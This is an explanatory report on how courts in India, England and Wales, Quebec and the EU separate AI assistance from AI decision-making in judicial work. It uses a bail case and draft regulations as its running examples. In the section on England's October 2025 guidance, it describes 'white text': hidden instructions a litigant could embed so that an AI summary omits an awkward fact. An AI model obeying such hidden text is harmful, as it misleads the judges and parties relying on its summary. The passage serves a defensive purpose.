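# Where courts draw the line between AI assistance and AI decision

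## How a court decision is made and where AI enters it

Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) in their daily work to transcribe hearings, translate judgments, summarise case files, find precedents and draft text. In the United States, some judges also receive a computed estimate of how likely an accused person is to reoffend. In China's national "smart courts" programme, some digital systems recommend similar cases, flag unusual outcomes or draft documents. Courts in India, Colombia and the United Kingdom also let judges use AI, and all these countries still require the judge to make the decision.

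In AI assistance, a judge uses an AI output as an aid but forms their own view of the facts, the law and the outcome. In an AI decision, the AI output in fact determines the outcome, whoever signs the order. The two can look identical from outside because the same judge signs the same kind of order in both. Following a single case from filing to signature helps to tell them apart.

A bail application asks a court to release an accused person before trial. Justice Mahadevan (2026) described the history of one in the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Zeba Khan versus State of U.P. & Others*. In August 2024, police in Uttar Pradesh opened a case against a man accused of forging a law degree and posing as an advocate. They arrested him in April 2025. A sessions judge refused him bail in May, and the Allahabad High Court granted it in July. The Supreme Court cancelled it in February 2026 because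 the High Court had relied on papers whose genuineness was still to be decided at trial, and because the accused had suppressed a record of nine police cases, including this one. The dispute was not about AI, but it depended on documents that a court missed or misread, and software can now handle documents at nearly every step of such a case.

### Filing, listing and language

The registry, a court's clerical office, checks a new application for defects and then registers it. The Allahabad High Court's *Report of Files Transferred to Registration* (2026), a one-day list from April, shows bail files sent for registration with their defects marked as cleared. The registry then lists the case before a judge, the court notifies the prosecution, and the prosecution answers with a status report. The Delhi High Court (2026) followed that sequence in a single judgment on four bail applications from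 the same police case.

AI tools already do some of this work. The Blavatnik School of Government's *India* (2026), an overview of AI in Indian criminal justice, describes a commercial platform whose products detect filing defects, group related cases and allocate them to judges. Most of this work is clerical, but it can still affect the outcome of a case. India's Supreme Court has directed that bail applications from people accused in the same police case go before the same judge, and has asked registries to attach a report of earlier and pending applications. If a tool misreads a case number, the application may go to a judge who doesn't know that a colleague recently refused bail to a co-accused. A filing defect flagged in error can also keep someone in custody for a few more days.

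The case papers may be in a language the judge does not work in. Transcription tools turn recorded speech into text, and translation tools turn text from one language into another, both by applying patterns learned from large numbers of examples. Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026) reports that AI translated Justice KV Viswanathan's first Supreme Court judgment into Hindi. "Leave granted", the formula by which the court admits an appeal, became a notice that the litigant's holiday had been approved. Anyone would catch that error, but a less obvious one is more dangerous. In the forged-degree case, the complainant's lawyers argued that even if the accused had not made the false papers himself, he had used and profited from them. A translation that turned "used" into "made" would read naturally but misstate the role of the accused, which is one of the factors a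 bail judge must weigh.

### Reading the file and finding the law

Next the judge has to learn what is in the file. Search and summary tools convert scanned papers into searchable text, pull out names, dates and events, and summarize the file. The Supreme Court of India has piloted one such tool, SUPACE. The Blavatnik School of Government describes its four parts: a file viewer with search, a chatbot that answers questions about the case, a fact extractor that sorts material under headings such as evidence and case law, and a word processor in which the judge can assemble the extracts into notes. Some newer search assistants retrieve relevant documents, then use a language model to write an answer from them.

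A summary changes a result mainly by what it leaves out. The High Court had a marksheet downloaded from a website, with a disclaimer that it should not be treated as an original. The investigating officer had a letter from the college stating that it taught no law course. A two-page summary could record "marksheet on file", omit the disclaimer and the letter, and still contain no false sentence. A judge who read only that summary would probably grant bail.

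Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, describe a version they call the "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by a system's speed and accuracy stops consulting the original databases and documents. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says judges must always read the underlying documents. This rule is sound, though following it uses up some of the time that a summary was meant to save.

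Chatbots such as ChatGPT enter the process at legal research. They are a form of generative AI, meaning models that produce new text in response to a request. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, which is trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The UK Judiciary explains that a public chatbot generates the combination of words its model predicts to be most likely, rather than looking up answers in an authoritative database, so its answer is not always the most accurate one.

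AI models can hallucinate, which means they produce plausible but false output, such as a precedent that does not exist. CEPEJ distinguishes output that contradicts the source text from output that adds something impossible or false to it. A summary of the police file can contain both kinds of error, while an invented precedent is an example of the second. The remedy is verification, which means checking AI output against the original source before relying on it.

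A judge checking a chatbot's answer can spot a fake case more easily than a one-sided account of a real one. Indian precedent holds that an accused person with a long criminal record can still get bail, but also that the record is a significant factor the court may not ignore. If a chatbot gave only the first point, with a genuine citation, confirming that the case exists would not reveal the omission. The judge would have to read the passage to find it.

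### Facts, law and outcome

Without trying the case, a bail judge takes a provisional view of whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the accusation, then considers its gravity, the likely sentence, the person's character and standing, and the danger that they will flee, offend again or influence witnesses. Several of these are predictions, which a judge can make with the help of a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date.

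*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, gives a notation for comparing the tool's prediction with the judge's. *Y* is the event being predicted, such as a failure to appear. The tool takes recorded characteristics *X*, such as age, charges and past convictions, and computes a prediction *f(X)*. The judge's prediction is *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* is relevant information the tool never receives, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. Because of this noise, a judge may predict worse than the tool despite knowing more.

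Most scores in use are simpler than the term AI suggests. The Public Safety Assessment, a well-known American instrument, uses nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated a weight for each by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for relating factors to the odds of an event, and then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make the score easy to add up. Someone must also divide the scale into categories. A person with an estimated 35% chance of reoffending is "high risk" if the threshold is 30%, but not if it is 40%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, because it determines how many people a court will hold needlessly to avoid a given number of wrongful releases. A judge who sees only the label "high" relies on that choice, perhaps without knowing that anyone made it.

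A score is also only as good as the record behind it. The accused in the forged-degree case had police cases in three states. A tool fed from one state's database would have computed a confident number from a fraction of them. (India's draft court regulations would forbid scoring of this kind altogether.)

The judge then applies the law by weighing all of this, without a formula, against the liberty of a person whom no court has convicted. A chatbot will still do this if asked. *Judge AI* (2026) instructed a popular language model to decide whole cases under conditions nearly identical to those in which human judges had decided them. In a bail court, the same request would return "grant" or "refuse" with an argument. If the judge reads that answer before opening the file, they may treat it as the default and see everything else as a reason to keep it or depart from it.

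### Reasons and signature

Under a provision reproduced by Tax Management India, an Indian court that grants bail in a serious case must record its reasons in writing. A trial-court order published by the Delhi Courts calls for brief reasons without a detailed examination of the evidence. Indian appeal courts repeatedly say that the reasons must reflect "application of mind". An appeal court cannot observe a judge's thinking, so it reads the order for signs that the judge considered the right factors.

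Generative AI makes written reasons weaker evidence that a judge weighed the relevant factors. A chatbot can write a fluent paragraph that names the gravity of the charge, the criminal record and the risk of flight, in the right order and for either outcome, even if no judge has weighed them. Short, formulaic orders are the easiest to imitate.

One response is disclosure, which means telling the parties that AI was used in a case and for what. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that a judge should tell the parties when an AI draft or recommendation influenced a judgment, and possibly give them the AI's report. The UK Judiciary, however, holds that judges have no general duty to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and that they are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. The signature gives the order its force and makes the signatory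 responsible for it, but it does not show how much the signatory read.

### Three tests for the line

Suppose an AI tool played some part in the bail order. Whether it assisted or decided depends on the test one applies.

The task test depends on what the tool did. Translation, search and summary count as assistance, while finding facts, applying law and choosing the outcome count as decision. European Union law relies on this test in places. Article 6(3) of the AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, relaxes the rules for systems that perform "a narrow procedural task", and Recital 61 sets apart purely ancillary work such as anonymising judgments. The test is attractive because a court can apply it in advance, from a list.

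The outcome test is whether the result would have been different without the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi frame it as a comparison between the decision a human makes alone and the one the same human makes with AI advice. The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, applied a related idea to consumer credit in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). An agency computed a score and a lender formally made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling interprets data-protection law and does not concern judges, but a similar arrangement is familiar in bail courts, where one body produces a score and another signs the decision.

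Under the authority test, only who has final authority matters. The decision is human if a judge could have refused the AI output and the order took effect only on the judge's approval. Many court rules express this as a requirement for a human in the loop, which means that a person must review an AI output and hold final authority before it takes effect.

Four variations on the bail case pull the tests apart.

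| What happens | Task test | Outcome test | Authority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary omits the police cases. The judge reads nothing else and grants bail. | Assistance | AI decision | Assistance |
| A search tool finds the police cases. The judge reads the papers and refuses bail. | Assistance | AI decision | Assistance |
| A chatbot drafts a refusal. The judge, who has read the file, had already decided to refuse. | AI decision | Assistance | Assistance |
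| Software refuses bail to everyone above a set score. A judge would have refused this person anyway. | AI decision | Assistance | AI decision |

All three tests treat the first two rows alike, even though the judge made the decision in only one of them. A tool changed the result in both, but the judge who decided consulted the papers, while the other relied only on the output. If applied bluntly, the outcome test therefore treats too much assistance as decision, because good assistance should change some outcomes. It is also hard to apply to a single order, since nobody sees what the judge would have decided alone.

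The task test is hard to apply to tools that do several jobs. The European Commission gives the example of a court system that searches earlier decisions for similar cases and then prepares suggested text for the final decision. One of its modules might count as merely preparatory on its own, but the Commission would classify the system by its combined effect on the outcome. This amounts to giving the outcome test priority over the task test.

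A judge passes the authority test by signing the decision, so a stronger test of meaningful review is needed alongside it. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information and freedom to reject the AI's output, and sometimes does. CEPEJ addresses freedom by advising that judges should not have to justify departing from an AI proposal. Time and information are harder to secure by rule because they depend on the judge's caseload and access to the original documents. Rejections matter because, if a reviewer has approved every output for a year, it is impossible to tell from the approvals alone whether the tool was excellent or the reviewer stopped checking.

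### What each kind of evidence can show

Written rules show what a court permits and whom it holds responsible, but not what judges do in practice. Observation of a working system can establish what the tool produces and at which step it reaches the judge, but seldom what the judge would have done without it. Case reports prove that something happened at least once. They cannot show how often it happens, because cases come to light only when a judge discloses the use or somebody catches a mistake. Surveys cover more courts, but their results depend on who replies and what they choose to report. When CEPEJ asked about generative AI in European courts in October 2025, 33 of the 43 states it approached answered. Experiments come closest to the outcome test, because researchers can give the tool to some judges, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. The result is still an average,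 so it cannot settle whether AI decided any particular case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that experimental tasks simplify the information real judges face, while observational studies of real decisions are more lifelike but leave researchers to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

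## Rules that list permitted and forbidden tasks

The task test is easy to write into rules, because a court can publish one list of tasks that AI may do and another of tasks it may not. It is harder to apply once someone uses the output of a permitted task. Summarising a file is usually permitted, but a judge who bases a finding on the summary alone has let AI do a forbidden task.

### Kerala's policy of July 2025

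The High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, was the first Indian court to list permitted and forbidden AI tasks. Its *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary* (2025) binds the state's trial judges and the people who assist them, including interns, and a breach can lead to disciplinary action. In *Bench and Bot*, a commentary on the policy, law student Jhalnia quotes the permitted uses: administrative assistance, legal research, transcription, translation and the summarising of case records.

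The central ban in the Kerala High Court's policy is that judges may not use AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. The word "findings" makes the ban broad. A finding is a court's conclusion on a single point of fact or law, and a judge may reach dozens of them before issuing one order, so the ban applies well before the final decision.

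Read literally, the ban also forbids legal research that the policy allows, because a tool that finds the controlling precedent helps the judge "arrive at" a finding of law. The policy's stated aim is to stop AI from becoming a substitute for decision-making or legal reasoning, so the ban makes more sense if it covers only uses that come close to such substitution. On that reading, though, whether a judge has broken the rule depends on how much thinking the judge did, which nobody else can see.

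Two of Kerala's other rules avoid that problem. Judges are to avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved them, and may use an approved tool only for the purpose for which they received it. The High Court restricted cloud services to protect confidentiality, since whatever a judge types into a public chatbot is sent outside the court. That restriction is also the easiest rule in the policy to enforce, because an inspector can establish a breach without asking what the judge was thinking.

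Each court must also keep a detailed log of every instance of AI use, naming the tool and how a person verified its output. Judges must check every citation, including those from legal databases that use AI to summarise or refine their results, and a judge or qualified translator must check translations. A supervisor can inspect the log for these checks, but a clerk can enter "verified by judge" on every line, whether or not the judge checked the output. Adding a column to record whether the judge changed or rejected the output would show after a year how often judges disagreed with the tool.

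Jhalnia criticizes the policy for not binding the High Court itself, where an error does more damage than in a trial court. High Courts supervise the district courts, which explains the policy's scope but does not really answer his objection. He also expects convenience to slowly wear down judges' habits until review becomes "mere ratification", but the log as designed could not show whether he is right.

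The Gujarat High Court's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration* requires research and legal assistants who use AI to help a judge to make sure the judge knows about it. Otherwise, a judge could sign an AI draft believing a clerk had written it, and would have no reason to check it for the kinds of errors chatbots make.

### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would extend the same design to every court in the country, and to tribunals and commissions that decide disputes. A committee headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha published the draft on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 20 June. After requests for more time, the Court's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments by stakeholders* (2026) moved the deadline to 15 July. Three days after that,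 LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported that an association of Supreme Court advocates had urged caution in deploying AI.

No court appears to have brought the regulations into force since. Jagran's Hindi news report *How are Indian courts changing amid the speed of AI?* (2026) still called them draft rules on 24 November 2026. If the text is finalised, the Chief Justice of each High Court would choose when it takes effect in that court and the courts below it, and could set different dates for different provisions. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026), the most detailed critique of the draft so far, proposes a limit of 24 months.

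Regulation 4 sets out the draft's main principle, human primacy. AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", every system may only assist, and only judicial officers have ultimate authority to determine law, fact and justice. In practice this is the authority test, which a judge can pass by signing whatever the software produces.

National Law University, Jodhpur raises this objection too, calling the problem automation bias. It argues that judges with heavy caseloads may defer to an AI summary or analysis regardless of regulation 4. The university would require any order that relies on AI output to show that the judge considered the facts and the law independently. But judges would have to show this through written reasons, which are weaker evidence of thought now that generative AI can produce them.

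#### A presumption in favour of AI

Regulation 16 requires every court to actively look for AI tools that improve access to justice, reduce delay or make administration more efficient. The presumption favours responsible adoption unless someone proves otherwise, and an authority that refuses or restricts a tool must record its reasons. Under regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", adoption is to be preferred where other things are equal. A proviso to regulation 16 forbids using AI to replace humans in decision-making or to predict the outcome of disputes.

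The case for this approach starts with the harm that court delays already cause, which rule-writers overlook if they count only the errors an AI tool may introduce. Tens of millions of cases are pending in India, and an accused person refused bail waits for trial in custody. In a London speech two days after publication, Chief Justice Surya Kant argued that AI could free judges to concentrate on the "inherently human aspects of adjudication", according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*.

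The presumption would also constrain a cautious High Court. The draft lets High Courts issue supplementary directions suited to local needs if these don't conflict with the national minimum standards. Kerala could probably keep its log, but it would have to record reasons for its general instruction to avoid cloud services and make the instruction no broader than the concern behind it requires. Confidentiality is a strong reason, though, and the draft itself restricts the transfer of sensitive court data to outside systems.

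#### The permitted list

Regulation 19 lists eleven kinds of permitted use. Each needs prior written approval, and nominated officers must supervise and verify it. The permitted uses include tasks for which Indian courts already have tools, such as translation (SUVAS) and research (SUPACE). The list is illustrative, and the authority can approve other uses in writing if it records its reasons.

The required human check varies by task. A designated officer must review a transcript and certify its accuracy. A person must verify that a translation is faithful to the original, and someone must review every output of a fraud-detection tool before anyone acts on it. Legal research, precedent retrieval, citation verification and document summarising share a single line of the list, which requires no check beyond the general duty. Yet chatbots invent cases when used for research, and a summarising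 tool can omit an important fact. Because the list also permits AI to verify citations, one AI tool could end up being used to check another's output.

A second weakness is how the draft separates administrative from adjudicatory work. It classes listing cases as administrative, along with filing and checking for defects, and Regulation 19 permits AI to help decide which cases a court hears first. For someone in custody, the hearing date determines how many more days they are held, even if the judge then grants bail.

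Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate who spoke to the Supreme Court Observer, sees no danger in AI-assisted listing. He thinks it could make the allocation of cases, which the Chief Justice alone now controls, more transparent. He also notes that software would have only the pleadings to work from, and lawyers slant those towards their clients. National Law University, Jodhpur objects that the draft gives no criteria for priority, and that a tool approved for scheduling could end up being used to rank cases without fresh scrutiny. Published criteria would help with both problems, because a litigant could then see why a case had moved down the list.

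#### The forbidden list

The draft describes the nine prohibitions in Regulation 20 as absolute, and Regulation 56 lets a Chief Justice relax other provisions but not these. Several still have exceptions. For instance, courts may not use personal data to train AI without prior approval, and may not use AI for continuous surveillance unless a law authorises it.

The ban on risk scoring has no exception. AI may not estimate flight risk or reoffending, evaluate eligibility for bail, or judge the credibility of a party or witness. A related clause forbids using AI to predict the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers. Because both clauses ban a type of tool, they can be enforced without asking how much weight a judge gave the result. However, the draft defines risk scoring as the use of an AI system, and AI as a machine-based system that infers and learns. A points checklist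 with fixed weights, which a clerk adds up by hand, arguably falls outside both definitions, although it produces the same kind of number.

National Law University, Jodhpur opposes a blanket ban and proposes sorting tools into tiers by risk, but its scheme puts risk scoring in the "unacceptable" tier. Its concern that an unalterable list will become outdated is more persuasive. The draft requires the Supreme Court's AI committee to review the regulations periodically but sets no interval.

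Another clause forbids any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system where it may materially affect a person's rights or liberty. National Law University, Jodhpur argues that a strict demand for explainability would exclude large language models because they are black boxes by construction. But the draft defines a system as explainable if it can give, on request, an account of its reasoning that a layperson can follow, and a chatbot will always supply one. The definition does not require anyone to test whether that account describes how the model produced its answer. The clause could therefore exclude every language model from a bail case or none of them, depending on who applies it.

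### What "solely" leaves open

Most importantly, the draft forbids any judgment, order or finding that comes from algorithmic decision-making "alone", or "solely" from material that an AI system generated, and it requires a human judge to have the determining say. The draft defines algorithmic decision-making broadly, as any use of algorithmic output to "inform, recommend, or arrive at" a decision. This definition covers even a judge who reads a list of search results, so the prohibition relies on the words "alone" and "solely" to separate assistance from decision.

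A companion clause bars AI from performing adjudication or sentencing without a human in the loop, and requires judges to treat AI output on such questions as advisory and evaluate it independently. Read alone, the first part implies that AI may perform sentencing as long as a human is in the loop, which regulation 4 rules out.

Suppose an approved AI tool reads the file after a conviction and recommends four years in prison, and the judge reads the recommendation and imposes that sentence. Under the draft, the tool could not predict reoffending, and it would need specific approval because sentencing advice is not on the permitted list. Such a tool is plausible because regulation 26 requires a committee to develop and deploy AI tools "to assist in adjudication". Which of the draft's rules, if any, would the judge have breached?

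A judge who adopts the number unchanged does not breach any rule, because a judge may evaluate a recommendation independently and agree with it. Requiring judges to depart from good advice would make no sense. Regulation 40 expressly gives the officer supervising a system discretion to accept, modify or reject its output.

The judge has breached the regulation if they made no independent evaluation or based the sentence solely on the tool's output, but either would be hard to prove. The judge heard the trial, or at least had the file, and can truthfully say they had seen more than the output. Even a glance at one other document makes "solely" hard to establish. The draft does not require the judge to note a provisional sentence before seeing the recommendation, or to explain why the recommendation was right. An appeal court would have the order and its reasons, which the same tool might have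 written.

Verification doesn't help much either. A person can check a translation against its original and a citation against a law report, but checking a recommended four-year sentence means doing the sentencing again, because there is nothing to compare it with.

The word "solely" works better when applied to individual findings. The prohibition covers any "finding of fact or law", so a judge who records that the accused has no other police cases, knowing this only from an AI summary, breaches it even if the rest of the order rests on careful reading. Such a finding can be tested, because the other side can show that the papers contradicted the summary. The prohibition applies as follows to the four bail cases used earlier to compare the three tests.

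| What happens | Kerala's policy | India's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A summary omits the police cases. The judge reads nothing else and grants bail. | Permits the summary from an approved tool, forbids the finding | Permits the summary, forbids a finding based solely on it |
| A search tool finds the police cases. The judge reads the papers and refuses bail. | Permits it, unless "arrive at" has its literal meaning | Permits it |
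| A chatbot drafts a refusal. The judge, who has read the file, had already decided to refuse. | Forbids it with an unapproved chatbot, unclear with an approved tool | Requires specific approval, but the outcome breaches no prohibition |
| Software refuses bail to everyone above a set score. | Forbids it | Forbids both the score and the automatic outcome |

The wording of both texts therefore separates the first two cases, which the three tests could not do. The distinction is harder to enforce, because the first judge's order would look much like any other unless somebody compared it with the file.

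The remedies put little pressure on the judge. Under regulation 21, a breach goes to the court's AI secretariat and then to a committee of judges, which may order remedial measures such as suspending the system. A party harmed by a prohibited use may apply for relief, but to the court that used the AI. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes sending such complaints to a higher court and extending the remedy to breaches of any regulation. The first change matters more, since a judge accused of not thinking independently should not rule on the accusation.

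### Permission to skip verification

Under Regulation 8, the officer who uses AI is solely accountable for the resulting decision and cannot plead that the system was opaque or hallucinated. Users must treat any output as advisory and take "reasonable care" to verify it before relying on it. The Supreme Court Observer notes that the draft gives little guidance on what reasonable care involves. It could mean reading every cited judgment in full, or confirming that each one exists.

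The first of two provisos lets the responsible officer waive verification for reasons recorded in writing. The second treats a tool as verified without individual checks if it does only administrative work and the secretariat has certified it as reliable.

National Law University, Jodhpur would delete the first proviso and keep a waiver only for clerical tasks that the secretariat has certified in advance. It warns that overburdened officers will use the wider waiver as a routine shortcut, and says this waiver contradicts the Supreme Court's warning that relying on unverified, invented precedents is a serious lapse. The regulation's structure supports the criticism, because the second proviso already covers reliable administrative tools and the first is needed only for uncertified tools and for work that bears on the decision.

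The draft does not explain why the first proviso is there, but its general approach suggests a defence. Under Regulation 12, safeguards should be proportionate to risk. A judge may have an urgent bail application on a Friday evening, a machine translation of one affidavit, and no translator until Monday. If the rule allowed no exceptions, the judge would either keep the applicant in custody over the weekend or quietly ignore the rule. Under the proviso, the judge must write down what nobody checked and why, and an appeal court can read the note. Officers who are short of time will skip some checks under any rule, so it is better to have them record what they skipped.

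This argument justifies an exception for emergencies, but the proviso allows a waiver for any reason. An officer could cite a heavy caseload, which most Indian courts have every day. The proviso also does not require the officer to tell the parties, who are best placed to notice a mistranslated affidavit or a missing page. The specific duty in regulation 19 to verify translations may override the waiver, but the draft does not settle this. An exception limited to urgent matters, with notice to both sides and a check afterwards, would keep most of the benefit.

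The waiver might also undermine the ban on relying solely on AI. No authority may relax the duty of independent evaluation in regulation 20, so a judge who waives verification must still evaluate any output that bears on the decision. But a judge can evaluate an argument and find it persuasive without checking that its leading case exists. If that counts as independent evaluation, a judge could rely on an invented precedent while complying with both regulations.

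### Registers, audits and incidents

Chapter V of the draft sets out how AI systems would be overseen. Before approving a system, the authority must receive an assessment of the system's purpose, training data, risks of bias and hallucination, and arrangements for human review. The authority may order a trial in an isolated environment, and courts may not use the trial's outputs in real decisions. Each court would keep a register of approved systems that lists their permitted purposes, suppliers, audits and recorded incidents. Systems already in use when the regulations take effect would be reviewed within a year.

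The draft requires in-house audits at least once a year and forbids courts to share source code, algorithms or datasets with outside auditors. National Law University, Jodhpur doubts that registries have the expertise, and proposes that vetted outsiders test how a system behaves without seeing its code. That seems right for the question at issue here, because an auditor can find out whether a summary tool omits adverse facts by giving it a hundred files and reading the summaries.

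The annual interval is harder to defend for language models, because suppliers may change a cloud-hosted model every week, and the system a court approved in January may behave differently by March. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes that any material update suspend the approval until a quick reassessment. It also recommends standing tests based on Indian law, in several languages, with minimum scores for approval. It warns that without these tests the assessment could become a "paper exercise", because nobody has defined how accurate a system must be.

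Each court's AI secretariat would record incidents in a database and pass the lessons to other courts. An incident is an event in which the use or failure of AI causes harm, infringes a right, disrupts a court process or breaches data security, or creates a substantial risk of doing so. The officer supervising a tool must immediately report any error with potential legal consequences. Reporting should work for errors that someone notices, such as a false citation, but it will work poorly when the officer accepts the tool's output uncritically and so misses the error.

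Kerala's short policy calls for a log of each use of AI, while the national register describes only the systems. The register could show that a High Court approved a summary tool in March and audited it the following February, but not that one judge used the tool in 400 bail cases, or what that judge checked. The draft does require courts to declare their own use of AI on a prescribed form, which might supply part of this record, but the published version does not include the form.

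### Quebec and the European Union

The courts of Quebec instead based their list on stages of a judge's work. Their joint guidelines of 2026 bar AI from legal reasoning, assessing evidence and drafting reasons. The prohibition applies to each stage, whether or not the AI output settled the result. A Quebec judge therefore could not answer a complaint by showing that the AI was only one influence among several.

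The ban on using AI to draft reasons is also valuable because writing them forces a judge to check whether the conclusion can be defended, and produces the text that an appeal court examines. Under India's draft, a judge with the necessary approval could decide first and have AI write the justification afterwards. Quebec's rule requires the judge to write it, which takes more time even when an AI draft would have been adequate. This rule also depends heavily on judges' honesty, since readers can seldom tell who wrote a finished paragraph.

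The European Union's AI Act leaves most of these uses lawful but regulates the systems. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts, but not if they perform purely ancillary tasks. Legal research, which India's draft lists alongside clerical work, therefore falls under the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems.

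The Act also sets a lower threshold than "solely". A system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it performs a limited task and poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. A tool that sways a judge who also reads the file would normally not meet that condition, though India's ban on outcomes reached by AI alone would not cover it. The Act's consequence is milder than a ban, since the court may keep using the tool with safeguards.

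Human oversight is one of those safeguards. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output, and can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. India's draft has no equivalent provision on automation bias. The awareness requirement is modest, since a judge can know about automation bias and still be subject to it.

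Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these high-risk obligations would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the kind of systems judges use.

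## Rules that rely on the judge's responsibility and on disclosure

Kerala's policy and India's draft regulations set rules by listing tasks. Other courts let judges use AI for many purposes but give them duties when they do. Judges must check the output, keep confidential material out of unsafe tools and answer for the result. In Colombia, they must also tell the parties that they used AI. These duties still apply when new tools appear, but judges are mostly left to enforce them on themselves, since colleagues and litigants rarely see how a judge works.

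Judicial independence helps explain this design. In *Courts*, a written answer to Parliament, the British justice minister Sackman (2025) said that the judiciary is constitutionally independent and sets its own policies on AI. A ministry that inspected how judges prepare their decisions would threaten that independence, so judges in England and Wales largely supervise themselves.

### England and Wales, 2023 to 2026

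A group of judges from across the court system wrote the first guidance in December 2023, and the Lady Chief Justice and three other senior judges endorsed it. Legal Futures reported in *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told* that the guidance was cautiously positive about the technology. The April and October 2025 versions keep the phrase "secondary tool" and the central rule that judges are personally responsible for material that goes out in their name.

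The guidance also covers clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers. If they use AI in their work for a judge, the judge should discuss it with them and make sure they use it appropriately. Gujarat's rule seems better because it requires the assistant to tell the judge, who may not think to ask.

The UK Judiciary lists some potentially useful tasks for AI, such as summarising long texts, suggesting topics for a presentation, prioritising emails and transcribing meetings. It does not recommend AI for legal analysis, or for research that turns up new information the judge cannot verify independently, but this is weaker than forbidding those uses. The reason it gives for avoiding legal analysis is that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason gets weaker as the tools improve, and a judge who found a chatbot's analysis convincing could reasonably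 think the advice no longer applied.

#### Confidentiality and Copilot

Judges may not enter information that is not already public into a public chatbot, and should treat whatever they type as published to the world. A judge who discloses private information by accident should contact their leadership judge and the Judicial Office, the body that supports the judiciary.

The confidentiality rule once prevented judges, in practice, from using AI for many of the suggested tasks. A judge in a family case, for example, could not ask a public chatbot to summarise a confidential file. In April 2025 the judiciary announced that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was available on all judicial devices. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published with the new guidance, whatever judges enter stays private while they are logged into their official accounts.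 Judges could now use a chatbot on their case papers, although the rule itself had not changed.

Copilot Chat arrived as part of a conventional software update. Natalie Byrom's report, summarised in ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*, argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology providers by default, and examines the risks for access to justice in family courts. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) adds that judges use AI informally, outside any pilot or design process. It finds that courts and others are adopting AI faster than researchers can produce independent evidence about its effects on the people the justice system serves.

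#### What changed in October 2025

The rule that judges must always read the underlying documents first appeared in the October 2025 version, six months after the Copilot announcement. In April the UK Judiciary had asked judges to check the accuracy of AI output, including summaries. The new rule also deals with omissions, because judges must read the file whatever the summary contains.

Reading the document itself also protects a judge against "white text", which the October version describes for the first time. White text is writing that software can read but a person cannot see on the page, such as white letters on a white background. A litigant could use it to hide an instruction to leave out an awkward fact, and an AI summary might then omit that fact.

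The October version also warns that wrong answers "are not infrequent" and tells judges to check final research against maintained, authoritative legal sources. The text dated 8 October has no separate section on Copilot, although judges still have the tool.

#### The position statement of October 2026

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has not updated the guidance since, but on 9 October 2026 it published a companion document, *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Its main audience is the senior judges who work with officials on adopting AI, but it also contains a rule for every judge. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

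Scottish Legal News' *England* summarises the statement as barring AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. The objection to AI analysis is now one of principle, so it would apply even if a chatbot's analysis were excellent.

Judges may use only approved tools, which must store data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have web access switched off. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance, which assumes that judges may use public chatbots for information that is already public. Without web access, a tool also cannot look up citations online, so the judge has to check them elsewhere. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess new products and uses before they go ahead, and staff can take concerns to it. The group supervises the choice of tools but leaves each judge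 to verify the summaries they produce.

#### Who has to tell whom

The position statement complements the guidance but does not replace it, so judges still have no general duty to describe their preparatory work. They may disclose their use of AI voluntarily, as one tax tribunal judge did in 2025.

Lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it either, though this depends on context. But if a judge suspects that a litigant without a lawyer used a chatbot to write a submission, the guidance says the judge may ask about it and about any checks the litigant made. It also says that these litigants rarely have the skills to check legal information, and that a chatbot may be their only source of advice.

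The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). If this becomes a rule, experts would have to tell the court when they used AI to prepare a report, but a judge who used AI to summarise that report would not have to tell the expert or the parties.

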